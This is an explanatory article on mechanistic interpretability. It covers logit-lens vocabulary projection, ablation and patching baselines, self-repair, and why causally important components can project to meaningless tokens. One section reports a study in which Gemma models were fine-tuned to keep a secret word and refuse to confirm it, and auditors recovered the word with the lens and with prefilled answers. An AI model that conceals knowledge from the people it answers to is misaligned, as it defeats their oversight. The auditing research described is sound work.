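# When causally important components of a language model have meaningless vocabulary projections

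## How a model's components are read as words

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain such a model by working out what its individual parts compute. One of the field's simplest tools turns a part into a list of words. A researcher multiplies the vector of numbers that the part produces by the matrix that the model uses to score words, and looks at the highest scores. For some parts the list has an obvious theme, such as drinks or relative pronouns. Other parts produce a jumble of unrelated word fragments, even though removing them changes the model's behaviour. We first need to know what the word list measures before we can explain how this happens, or how much it should worry someone who has to judge whether a model is safe.

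### From tokens to scores

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2-small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming directions inside models, gives the vector's length as 768 numbers in GPT-2-small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2-small and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

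At each token position, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

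Attention heads and neurons do most of this reading and adding. Attention heads move information between positions. A head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the stream at the current one. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. A neuron works within a single position. It compares the stream with its input weights to get one number, its activation, and then adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that number. In the gated layers of many recent models, two input vectors set the activation instead of one (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*), but the output works the same way. A component is a part that a researcher can study alone, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a single direction in the space of possible streams.

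After the last layer the model has to turn the stream back into a choice among tokens. It does so with the unembedding, a matrix usually written W_U:

logits = W_U · norm(h)

Here h is the final residual stream, norm rescales it to a standard size, and W_U has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, or score, is the dot product of its row with the rescaled stream. The logit is large when the two point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

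### One product, three uses

W_U can multiply any vector of the right length, and vocabulary projection means applying it to vectors other than the last layer's output. Applying it to the residual stream from a middle layer is called the logit lens, and shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Applying it to the output of one head or layer shows how much that component raises or lowers each token's logit. A fixed weight vector, such as a neuron's output vector, can be projected without running the model on any text.

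The additive design of the stream ties the three uses together. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, set out the algebra for the layers that hold the neurons. If the stream is x and the layer adds o, then

W_U (x + o) = W_U x + W_U o

so the scores after the layer are the scores before it plus the layer's own contribution. The layer's output is in turn a sum over neurons, each adding its output vector v multiplied by its activation m. The product W_U v never changes, and it ranks the whole vocabulary once and for all; the text at hand only determines m. Exponentiation turns these additions into multiplications. A neuron therefore multiplies each token's weight in the softmax by exp(m × s), where s is that token's score in W_U v. With a positive activation, tokens at the top of the ranking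 gain and tokens at the bottom lose.

The derivation leaves out the rescaling step, which depends on the whole stream and so does not split neatly into parts. Geva and colleagues put the step back and confirmed that their findings held.

Linearity guarantees that the sums come out right, but a middle layer's vector may still be meaningless when projected through W_U. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, giving exactly the same answers even though every intermediate projection was gibberish. The blog post that made the method popular argues that this is unlikely because each layer computes x + f(x), which leaves x in its old coordinates unless training favors changing them.

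### Where the practice came from

In the post *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at every other layer. After the words "GPT-3, an", middle layers gave "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the start of "autoregressive", they gave first "oreceptor" and then the correct "oregressive". The top tokens were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of the right part of speech, and then guesses close to the final one, often well before the last layer.

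The post also gave a warning that later users have not always repeated. Its author called the method a lens because it is one way of extracting information from the activations, and expected them to hold other information that no list of token scores would show. In one of the post's examples, the text included the phrase "when people say plasma", then began to repeat it and stopped just before the second "plasma". The model predicted the word correctly, but the lens ranked it poorly at that position until the last layers. The network had kept enough information about the word somewhere to copy it, in a form that the lens did not pick up at that position.

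Work on neurons followed within months. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) projected the output vectors of neurons in a 16-layer model onto the vocabulary. They compared each neuron's top token with the next word in the training passage that activated it most. In the first ten layers the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is small but thousands of times above chance. They acknowledge that the method "naïvely" treats all layers as sharing one space, and suggest that the lower layers may not.

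Geva and colleagues (2022) no longer required a neuron's top tokens to predict the next word, only to have something in common. Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens of each sampled neuron and marked any pattern that covered at least four. The top tokens of one neuron in GPT-2 included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi"; those of another included "which", "whose", "whom" and related words. Geva and colleagues also put the readings to practical use. By increasing the activations of just ten such neurons, they cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half. Dar and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to a transformer's parameters in general. They trained GPT-2 further on film reviews, projected the changes in its weights, and got words that people use to praise or criticise a film.

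Reading components as words is now routine. Meta's *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) shows which tokens any head or neuron promotes and suppresses when a user clicks on it. In one example, a small model completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732, and a late layer promotes numbers above 32, so that the war ends after it starts. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) praise vocabulary projection for being direct and needing little computation. They also classify its evidence as only correlational and note that it depends on the component sharing the output's coordinates. Newer methods try to relax this requirement, including the Jacobian lens from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

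### A secret word

One success of the lens helps show why people trust it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each copy gave hints about a secret noun, never said it, and refused to confirm it even when the player guessed right. The noun appeared nowhere in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

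For the copy whose word was "smile", the logit lens showed a clear peak in the probability of that token around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. To turn this into a procedure, the researchers averaged each token's lens probability at layer 32 over the model's whole reply, removed the tokens that appeared in the reply, and kept the top five. For 75% of the copies, at least one of the lists from ten prompts contained the secret word, whereas asking the models directly never revealed it.

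However, a second language model found the word for 95% of the copies just by reading the hints, with one guess per prompt. The secret was also a single token, which Cywiński and colleagues point out is the form best suited to a lens over tokens. Their follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added other kinds of secret. Readings from the lens consistently helped an automated auditor, but less than the best methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs, such as starting the model's answer with "My secret is". So the lens can recover something that a model has learned to withhold, but it is harder to tell from such a success what the lens misses.

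### A component that projects to nothing

A model small enough to work by hand shows how a component can decide an answer and still leave no trace in its projection. Let the residual stream have three dimensions and start at zero, and ignore the rescaling step. The vocabulary has three tokens, with these rows in the unembedding:

- yes: (1, 0, 0)
- no: (−1, 0, 0)
- maybe: (0, 1, 0)

Component A writes (2, 0, 0). Its projection gives "yes" a score of 2, "no" a score of −2 and "maybe" a score of 0, so A appears to promote "yes". Component B writes (0, 0, 2). Its dot product with every row is zero, so by this reading B does nothing.

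A later neuron depends only on the third coordinate of the stream. It computes ReLU(third coordinate − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds that amount times (−3, 0, 0) to the stream. When A and B are both present, the stream reaches the neuron as (2, 0, 2), so the neuron computes 2 − 1 = 1 and adds (−3, 0, 0). The final stream is (−1, 0, 2), and "no" has the highest score.

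Ablating a component means removing its contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value (researchers dispute which replacement makes the fairer test). If we ablate B, the stream is (2, 0, 0) when it reaches the neuron. The neuron then computes ReLU(−1) = 0 and adds nothing to the stream, and the answer is "yes".

| | Stream before the neuron | Neuron adds | Final stream | Scores: yes, no, maybe | Answer |
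|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B present | (2, 0, 2) | (−3, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 2) | −1, 1, 0 | no |
| B ablated | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2, −2, 0 | yes |
| A ablated | (0, 0, 2) | (−3, 0, 0) | (−3, 0, 2) | −3, 3, 0 | no |

Ablating B raises the probability of "yes" from about 9% to about 87%. In the last row, ablating A, the component with the clear reading, changes the scores but not the answer. A projection measures a component's direct contribution to the scores, but B affects them only through another component that takes B's output as input.

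Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the embedding and unembedding vectors concentrate in a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studied 12-layer models of GPT-2-small's size. At every depth, the token scores of what attention wrote were at 75 to 96 degrees to the model's final scores, so they bore little relation to the coming prediction. Oskin also tilted the vectors that attention averages. A ten-degree tilt towards the output directions did, on average, 64 times as much damage as a random tilt of the same size. The difference nearly disappeared when each position kept its own vector instead of averaging. Oskin's explanation is that attention blends vectors from many positions, and that vectors carrying next-word predictions would blur one another.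 These results match B only loosely, because token scores can be at right angles to the final scores without being zero, and the models are small. But the explanation gives a reason why a network might do useful work in directions that have little effect on W_U's output.

### Every vector has a top ten

In the toy model, B's scores are all exactly zero, so it is easy to see that B has no meaningful vocabulary projection. A real W_U has tens of thousands of rows in a space of a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, and hardly any vector is orthogonal to all of them. A real counterpart of B therefore gets small scores with no particular pattern. Software still sorts these scores and prints the top ten tokens in the same format it uses for "coffee" and "tea".

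People are good at finding themes in such lists. Geva and colleagues tested for this in the 2022 paper by including random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In GPT-2, the annotators fitted 37% of the real neurons' top tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for the random vectors. In a second model, whose vocabulary consists of whole words, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. Real neurons therefore score well above noise overall, but a theme that covers a handful of tokens in one list is weak evidence. The annotators also found it hard to interpret rare words and fragments out of context, and Geva and colleagues expect that the annotators missed real patterns.

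Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis to help judge whether a neuron's token list is meaningful. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens score far above or below the rest, and low when the scores form an ordinary bell curve, as those of a random vector tend to. They compared neurons that earlier researchers had tied to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron was at the 90th percentile for kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B, another open model. Low kurtosis is a reasonable sign that a list may be noise, though it can also come from a neuron that mixes several concepts.

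### Meaningless and illegible

A component's vocabulary projection is meaningless when its top tokens share no more of a theme than a random vector's would. This describes the component under only one reading method. Calling the component illegible is a much stronger claim, because it means that nobody can state the component's function and test that statement by any method. People can easily infer the stronger claim from the weaker one when the top tokens look unrelated.

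B is legible even though its projection is empty. Its function is to switch on the later neuron, whose own output vector, (−3, 0, 0), projects plainly to "no". This explanation can be tested. If B wrote (0, 0, c) instead of (0, 0, 2), then for any c above 1 the first coordinate would end at 2 − 3(c − 1), and the answer should change from "yes" to "no" as c passes 5/3. A researcher can check this by setting c to 1.5 and then to 1.8. The explanation came from finding the part that reads B's output and working out what that part does with it, not from projecting B onto the vocabulary. To call B illegible, someone would have to try this method and the others that researchers have, and find no explanation that survived a test.

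## What it means for a component to be causally important

In the toy model, ablating component B turned the answer from "no" to "yes". Real models rarely give such a clean result. The same attention head can look essential in one experiment and useless in another, because a claim of causal importance rests on four choices: the behaviour to measure, the inputs, the intervention and the baseline. For an experiment that replaces a component's output, we can write all four in one line:

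effect of c = average over inputs x of [M(x) − M(x, with c set to b)]

M measures the behaviour, for example by the score of the right answer. The intervention replaces the normal output of component c with a baseline value b. The effect is positive when c supports the behaviour and negative when c works against it.

How important a component appears depends on the measure and the inputs used to test it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They mostly favor the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. As an example of how inputs matter, a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" has to handle both the landmark and the language of the sentence, so varying the landmark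 will identify different components than varying the language.

### Removing a component

Zero ablation is the simplest way to remove a component, but zero is not a neutral value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input and later layers depend on it, zero ablation will do a lot of damage even though the head carries almost no information about the text.

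Mean ablation is flawed because it can insert a value that the component never produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a component whose outputs all lie on a circle, so that their average is the centre. Resample ablation avoids this by inserting the component's output on another input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose inserting the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

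If one of these ablations breaks the behaviour, that is evidence that whatever it removed was necessary for the behaviour on these inputs. The result is less informative if the behaviour survives, because another component may have compensated for the loss.

### Moving activations between runs

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In noising, the researcher copies an activation from the run on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", into the run on the clean prompt about the Colosseum. If the model stops answering "Rome", the original activation was necessary for that answer. In denoising, or restoration, the researcher copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the model then answers "Rome", the clean activation was sufficient to restore the answer.

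Sufficiency here depends on everything that contributed to the activation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then turns the pair into "Prize". Noising shows that both components are necessary. Restoring the head alone does not recover the answer, but restoring the neuron alone does, because its clean activation already includes the effect of the head's output.

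The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When they added random noise to the subject of the sentence, restoring the layers of neurons showed a clear peak of importance around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, where it hardly stood out. They suspect that the noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use.

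### Adding a vector

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. If a behaviour appears, the vector was sufficient to produce it at that strength and in those contexts. This does not show that the model uses the same direction when it produces the behaviour without steering.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put ablation and steering on a single scale, called dose. They paired true statements with false ones that differ only in the fact asserted, and recorded a component's activation on both. A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it is, 0 sets it halfway between the two recorded values, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. With zero and mean ablation, the researcher doesn't choose the dose, and it varies from prompt to prompt. Strong steering goes beyond −1, which moves the activation further than switching to the opposite statement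 would.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a changed answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the output to zero | The model needs the output, perhaps only its constant part |
| Mean ablation | Sets the output to its average | The model needs the output to vary with the input |
| Resampling or noising | Inserts the output from another input | The model needs what differs between the two inputs |
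| Restoration | Inserts a clean output into a corrupted run | The output is enough to bring the answer back in that run |
| Steering | Adds a vector | The vector is enough to produce the behaviour at that strength |

### When either of two components is enough

A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary if another component can replace it. Suppose that components P and Q each write 1 to the same coordinate of the residual stream. A later neuron computes ReLU(1 − p − q), where p and q are the two contributions, and lowers the right answer's score by four times the result. Without the neuron, the right answer leads by 3. If either contribution is set to zero, the neuron still outputs 0 and the lead stays at 3. If both are set to zero, the neuron outputs 1 and the right answer trails by 1.

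| | Neuron's activation | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q present | 0 | 3 |
| P ablated | 0 | 3 |
| Q ablated | 0 | 3 |
| Both ablated | 1 | −1 |

A researcher who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither matters, but removing both destroys the answer. If we start from the last row and restore only P, the lead returns to 3, so P is sufficient. The same is true of Q. If the answer had required both components, ablating them one at a time would have identified both, and restoring only one would have done nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against assuming that the two directions of patching are symmetric.

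Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2-small favours "Mary", and researchers have traced this preference to three "name mover" heads that copy the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three changes Mary's lead over John, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

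To find backups, Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much each one's ablation effect grows when the name movers are removed. This ranking scores 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in activation, gradient and ablation effect, so no score computed from these would separate the two.

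### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it while comparing vocabulary projection with ablation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts. Projecting a layer's output measures its direct effect on the score of the model's preferred token, while ablating the layer measures its total effect, including any changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the score by less than the direct effect. They had expected it to lower the score by at least that much, since ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. But when they ablated one attention layer, a later one increased its contribution. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers,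 these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

A layer can have a large, readable effect on the scores and still seem unimportant when someone removes it, which is the reverse of what happened with component B.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much a model self-repairs on ordinary text after ablating a single attention head. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Possibly 30% of it came from the final rescaling step. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

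Ahmad and colleagues argue that the parts of a model that compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it before the ablation. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two "core" neurons that carry just over half of the total effect on true-or-false verdicts. They then selected other directions whose vocabulary projections include words for truth or falsity, and varied the strength of the core's signal. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded almost linearly, and 52 of these moved against the core, supporting the verdict more as the core's signal weakened. The study tested only directions with readable tokens and signal strengths within the natural range, so it does not rule out dormant backups elsewhere. Either way, ablating one component can understate what it normally does.

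The same experiment shows that readable projections can be misleading. Some directions that promote words for truth had no effect on the verdict in the intact model, and others worked against it.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

A component's causal importance also may not match how well a more flexible method can read information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examines a 12-layer vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information for the final classification. Huang and Chang trained the network to count black squares and rectangles in synthetic images, with 100 images for each count from 1 to 10, until it made no mistakes on the training or test images.

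In the main experiment, one image held a square and a rectangle, and the other held only the square. Huang and Chang copied the square's token from one run into the same layer of the other. In the middle layers, copying it from the two-shape image changed the count from 1 to 2, and copying it in the other direction changed the count from 2 to 1. Both images contain the square, so a token that described only its own patch should not have changed the count. Copying the square's token had no effect in the final layers, which were the only layers where copying the CLS token changed the count.

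They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the count from a single token. In the middle layers, the probes predicted the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, although copying that token did not change the answer. The probes were much less accurate on the object tokens, which did change the answer when copied. Accuracy on object tokens passed 90% only in the final layers, where those tokens no longer affected the answer.

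Further tests suggest that the middle-layer tokens carried a rough signal rather than an exact total. One image had four objects and the other had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token from the first image into the second raised the count from 1 to 2. Copying a square's token as well raised it to 3, but adding a second square never produced 4. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 image pairs. They tentatively suggest that attention collects the count from the object tokens in the middle layers and has finished doing so by the end of the model.

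The study covers one network on an artificial task, and a linear probe misses information stored nonlinearly. The network also has no vocabulary, so the study does not test vocabulary projection. But a probe trained to find the count should be more likely to detect it than a fixed word list, and even the probe was a poor guide to which tokens drove the answer.

### A mechanism that the patch creates

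Researchers often patch a single direction of a component's activation instead of the whole activation, and they may train the direction instead of choosing it by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, adjusts a direction until patching along it makes the model give the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can create the mechanism it seems to reveal.

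"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" uses a network with three hidden units to show how patching can change the output by activating a dormant pathway. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in the value from the input 5 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The inputs differ along this direction only because of the first unit, but the patch spreads the difference over both, changing (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the network stored its input in this direction, but here it changes only because the patch made the second unit nonzero.

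Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2-small. On the task with Mary and John, they trained a direction among the neurons of layer 8 to represent which name comes first, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. Patching along the direction cut the right name's lead by 46.7%, while patching all of the layer's neurons increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights cancel, the effect fell to 13.5%. DAS can also find directions that the model does use. A direction trained on the residual stream after the same layer cut the lead by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after they removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers.

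Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them had helped to develop. They apply the removal test to the small network's third unit, which does carry the input. Once they remove the part that the output weights cancel, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct explanation. They add that the 46.7% effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already responded to this point, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three with effects of this size would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that a separate experiment on factual recall trained each direction on a single pair of facts. They consider these results discoveries about how networks spread information across units, and think "illusion"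 is the wrong word for them.

The reply weakens the removal test but not the simpler comparison, in which patching the whole layer did not reproduce the direction's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, build on this comparison because copying the whole state involves no training and so shows what the network itself produces. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer the opposite way, and the usual DAS objective rewards finding such parts. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a trained direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across their experiments, changing only the training objective to target the network's own effect removed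 most of the excess.

A direction that has a larger effect than the whole residual stream is not necessarily spurious. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust has an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, divide departures from a model's normal states into harmless ones and "pernicious" ones, which work through a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that there is no ground truth in a real network for telling the two apart.

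### Before unreadability becomes a puzzle

If a trained direction projects to a jumble of word fragments, the problem may be with the direction itself. The same is true of any component whose causal importance is supported only by a weak experiment, so it makes sense to check that the component is important before trying to explain its projection.

Ablating the same number of random components tests whether the selected ones matter more than others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that mean-ablating the 1% of units most associated with a grammatical pattern lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average. Ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the damage did not depend on which units were ablated. The difference is much larger in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where zeroing five selected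 heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on a test of maths word problems by 40.6%, against 6% for five random heads. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, damage and overall change to the output, and found that removing these sets did not expose the backups.

Testing components on held-out inputs helps rule out those that matter only on the examples used to find them. The study of grammatical agreement selected its units on 500 sentence pairs and tested them on another 500. But a misleading effect can also persist on new inputs, as Makelov and colleagues found when they tested their layer-8 direction on new names and sentence templates.

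Comparing several baselines shows how much a component's measured importance depends on the replacement value. In the agreement study, the damage from zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean ablation for the same reason. If a component matters only under zero ablation, its only important contribution may be a constant offset, and there is little reason to expect that offset to project to words about the task.

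The last check is to measure behaviour beyond one token's score. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which halves the logit difference without changing the model's answer. Logit differences can also mislead in restoration experiments, where the corrupted model initially scores the wrong answer higher. A patch that only damages the model will flatten its predictions and lower the wrong answer's score, which looks like a partial recovery of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual answers' scores as well as their difference. For a claim about behaviour, a researcher should also check whether the model's answers change and whether it can still do unrelated tasks.

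## When the reading method is at fault

A component that passes these checks may still project to a jumble of tokens because the logit lens is poorly suited to it. Two newer methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, correct some of the logit lens's faults, and the Jacobian lens turns many unreadable activations into words. The paper that introduced the Jacobian lens also estimated that only a small share of a model's internal state takes the form of words.

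### Testing whether a list is meaningless

A researcher can test whether a list is meaningless by comparing it with lists from random vectors, as Geva and colleagues did. For a fair comparison, the random vectors should vary in the same way as real activations, which vary far more in some directions than in others. The researcher can also compare the list with those the lens gives for other inputs, because a lens can rank the same tokens highly whatever the input. In one test on GPT-2, a modified lens seemed to predict the next token well, but across 60 prompts only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

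Kurtosis, which Avrahamy and colleagues use for the same purpose, has an exact formula. If s is a token's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole vocabulary's scores, then

excess kurtosis = average of ((s − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve. Even with that distribution, the best of 50,000 tokens scores about four standard deviations above the mean, so a high top score is weak evidence by itself. If ten of the tokens scored ten standard deviations above the mean of the rest, excess kurtosis would rise to about 1.8. But ten unrelated fragments would raise it as much as ten names of drinks, because kurtosis doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

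Blind rating can test whether a component's list of top tokens has a meaningful theme. A rater who knows that a component affects refusals will tend to notice words about refusing. To prevent this, a researcher can mix the component's list with lists from random vectors and other components, remove the labels, and ask raters to name each list's theme or say that it has none. A second group can then try to match the themes to the lists.

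The strictest test is to use the list to predict what an intervention will do on new inputs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6, as expected if that reading is right.

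If steering with a component raises the probability of the same odd fragments that its list shows, the list is accurate even if it has no apparent theme. It remains unclear what the fragments have in common.

### Faults of the logit lens

The logit lens leaves out everything that the later layers would have added. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make this explicit by writing the model's final scores in terms of the stream h at a middle layer:

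logits = W_U · norm(h + everything that later layers add)

The logit lens sets the second term, the later additions, to zero. This causes little error if those additions average to zero. But if they usually include the same constant vector, omitting it biases the lens's lists towards the same tokens on every input.

Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, both under the lens and in the model's real output. They compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. In EleutherAI's open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of two models in EleutherAI's Pythia family, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

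The coordinates also drift from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, the residual stream's pattern of variation differed more between layers that were further apart, and the final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. Two dimensions that first appeared at layer 4 varied so much that they hid this drift until Belrose and colleagues removed them. The unembedding fits the last layer's coordinates, so it can give a misleading projection of a vector that an earlier layer wrote in slightly different coordinates.

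The reliability of the logit lens depends on the model. It works reasonably well for GPT-2, but in GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, even in a version that keeps the model's last layer. A meaningless projection from layer 10 of GPT-Neo is therefore almost no evidence about the component that produced it. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token at more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read rather than a prediction of the next one.

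Changing coordinates cannot help when a concept has no single token. Gurnee and colleagues found that "blackmail" appears under their lens only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A reader may guess the rest of these words, but other concepts may be spread over many tokens and be unrecognisable.

The model's vocabulary therefore partly determines what a lens can show. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, gives an example from Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases. The lens showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" after puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, where the genre of the text was unclear. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to notice a pun or continue a rhyme, but removing their directions had little effect. The reviewer calls the finding preliminary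 and suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar states. If so, a lens over single English tokens would have no token that expresses them.

### Accurate probes with unreadable weights

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) shows that a signal can be easy to detect and still project to nothing recognisable. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and many of those steps are unnecessary. The researchers removed steps from solutions to maths problems for as long as the model still reached the right answer in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text was still something the model might plausibly write. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and problem set.

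They then trained probes to tell the important steps from the removable ones using the model's activations. The probes were right at least about 80% of the time in five models, where guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the text, was right at most 60% of the time. The activations at a step depend only on that step and the text before it, so the signal is present before the model writes the later steps that use it.

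To see what such a probe had learned, Nikankin and colleagues trained a simpler version with one weight vector per layer and projected each vector onto the vocabulary. At layer 11 of one model, the top tokens included "accommodating", "_plugins", "imaginative" and "akter". They found no meaningful list of top tokens at any layer of any model.

The list at layer 23 shows why such a judgement needs more than a quick look at the tokens. Nikankin and colleagues had separately found that their main probe's predictions did not correlate strongly with the count of numbers in each step, or with the step's length, position or several other surface features. Yet six of the list's ten top tokens are three-digit numbers, such as "770" and "944", so a reader might conclude that the probe responds to steps containing numbers.

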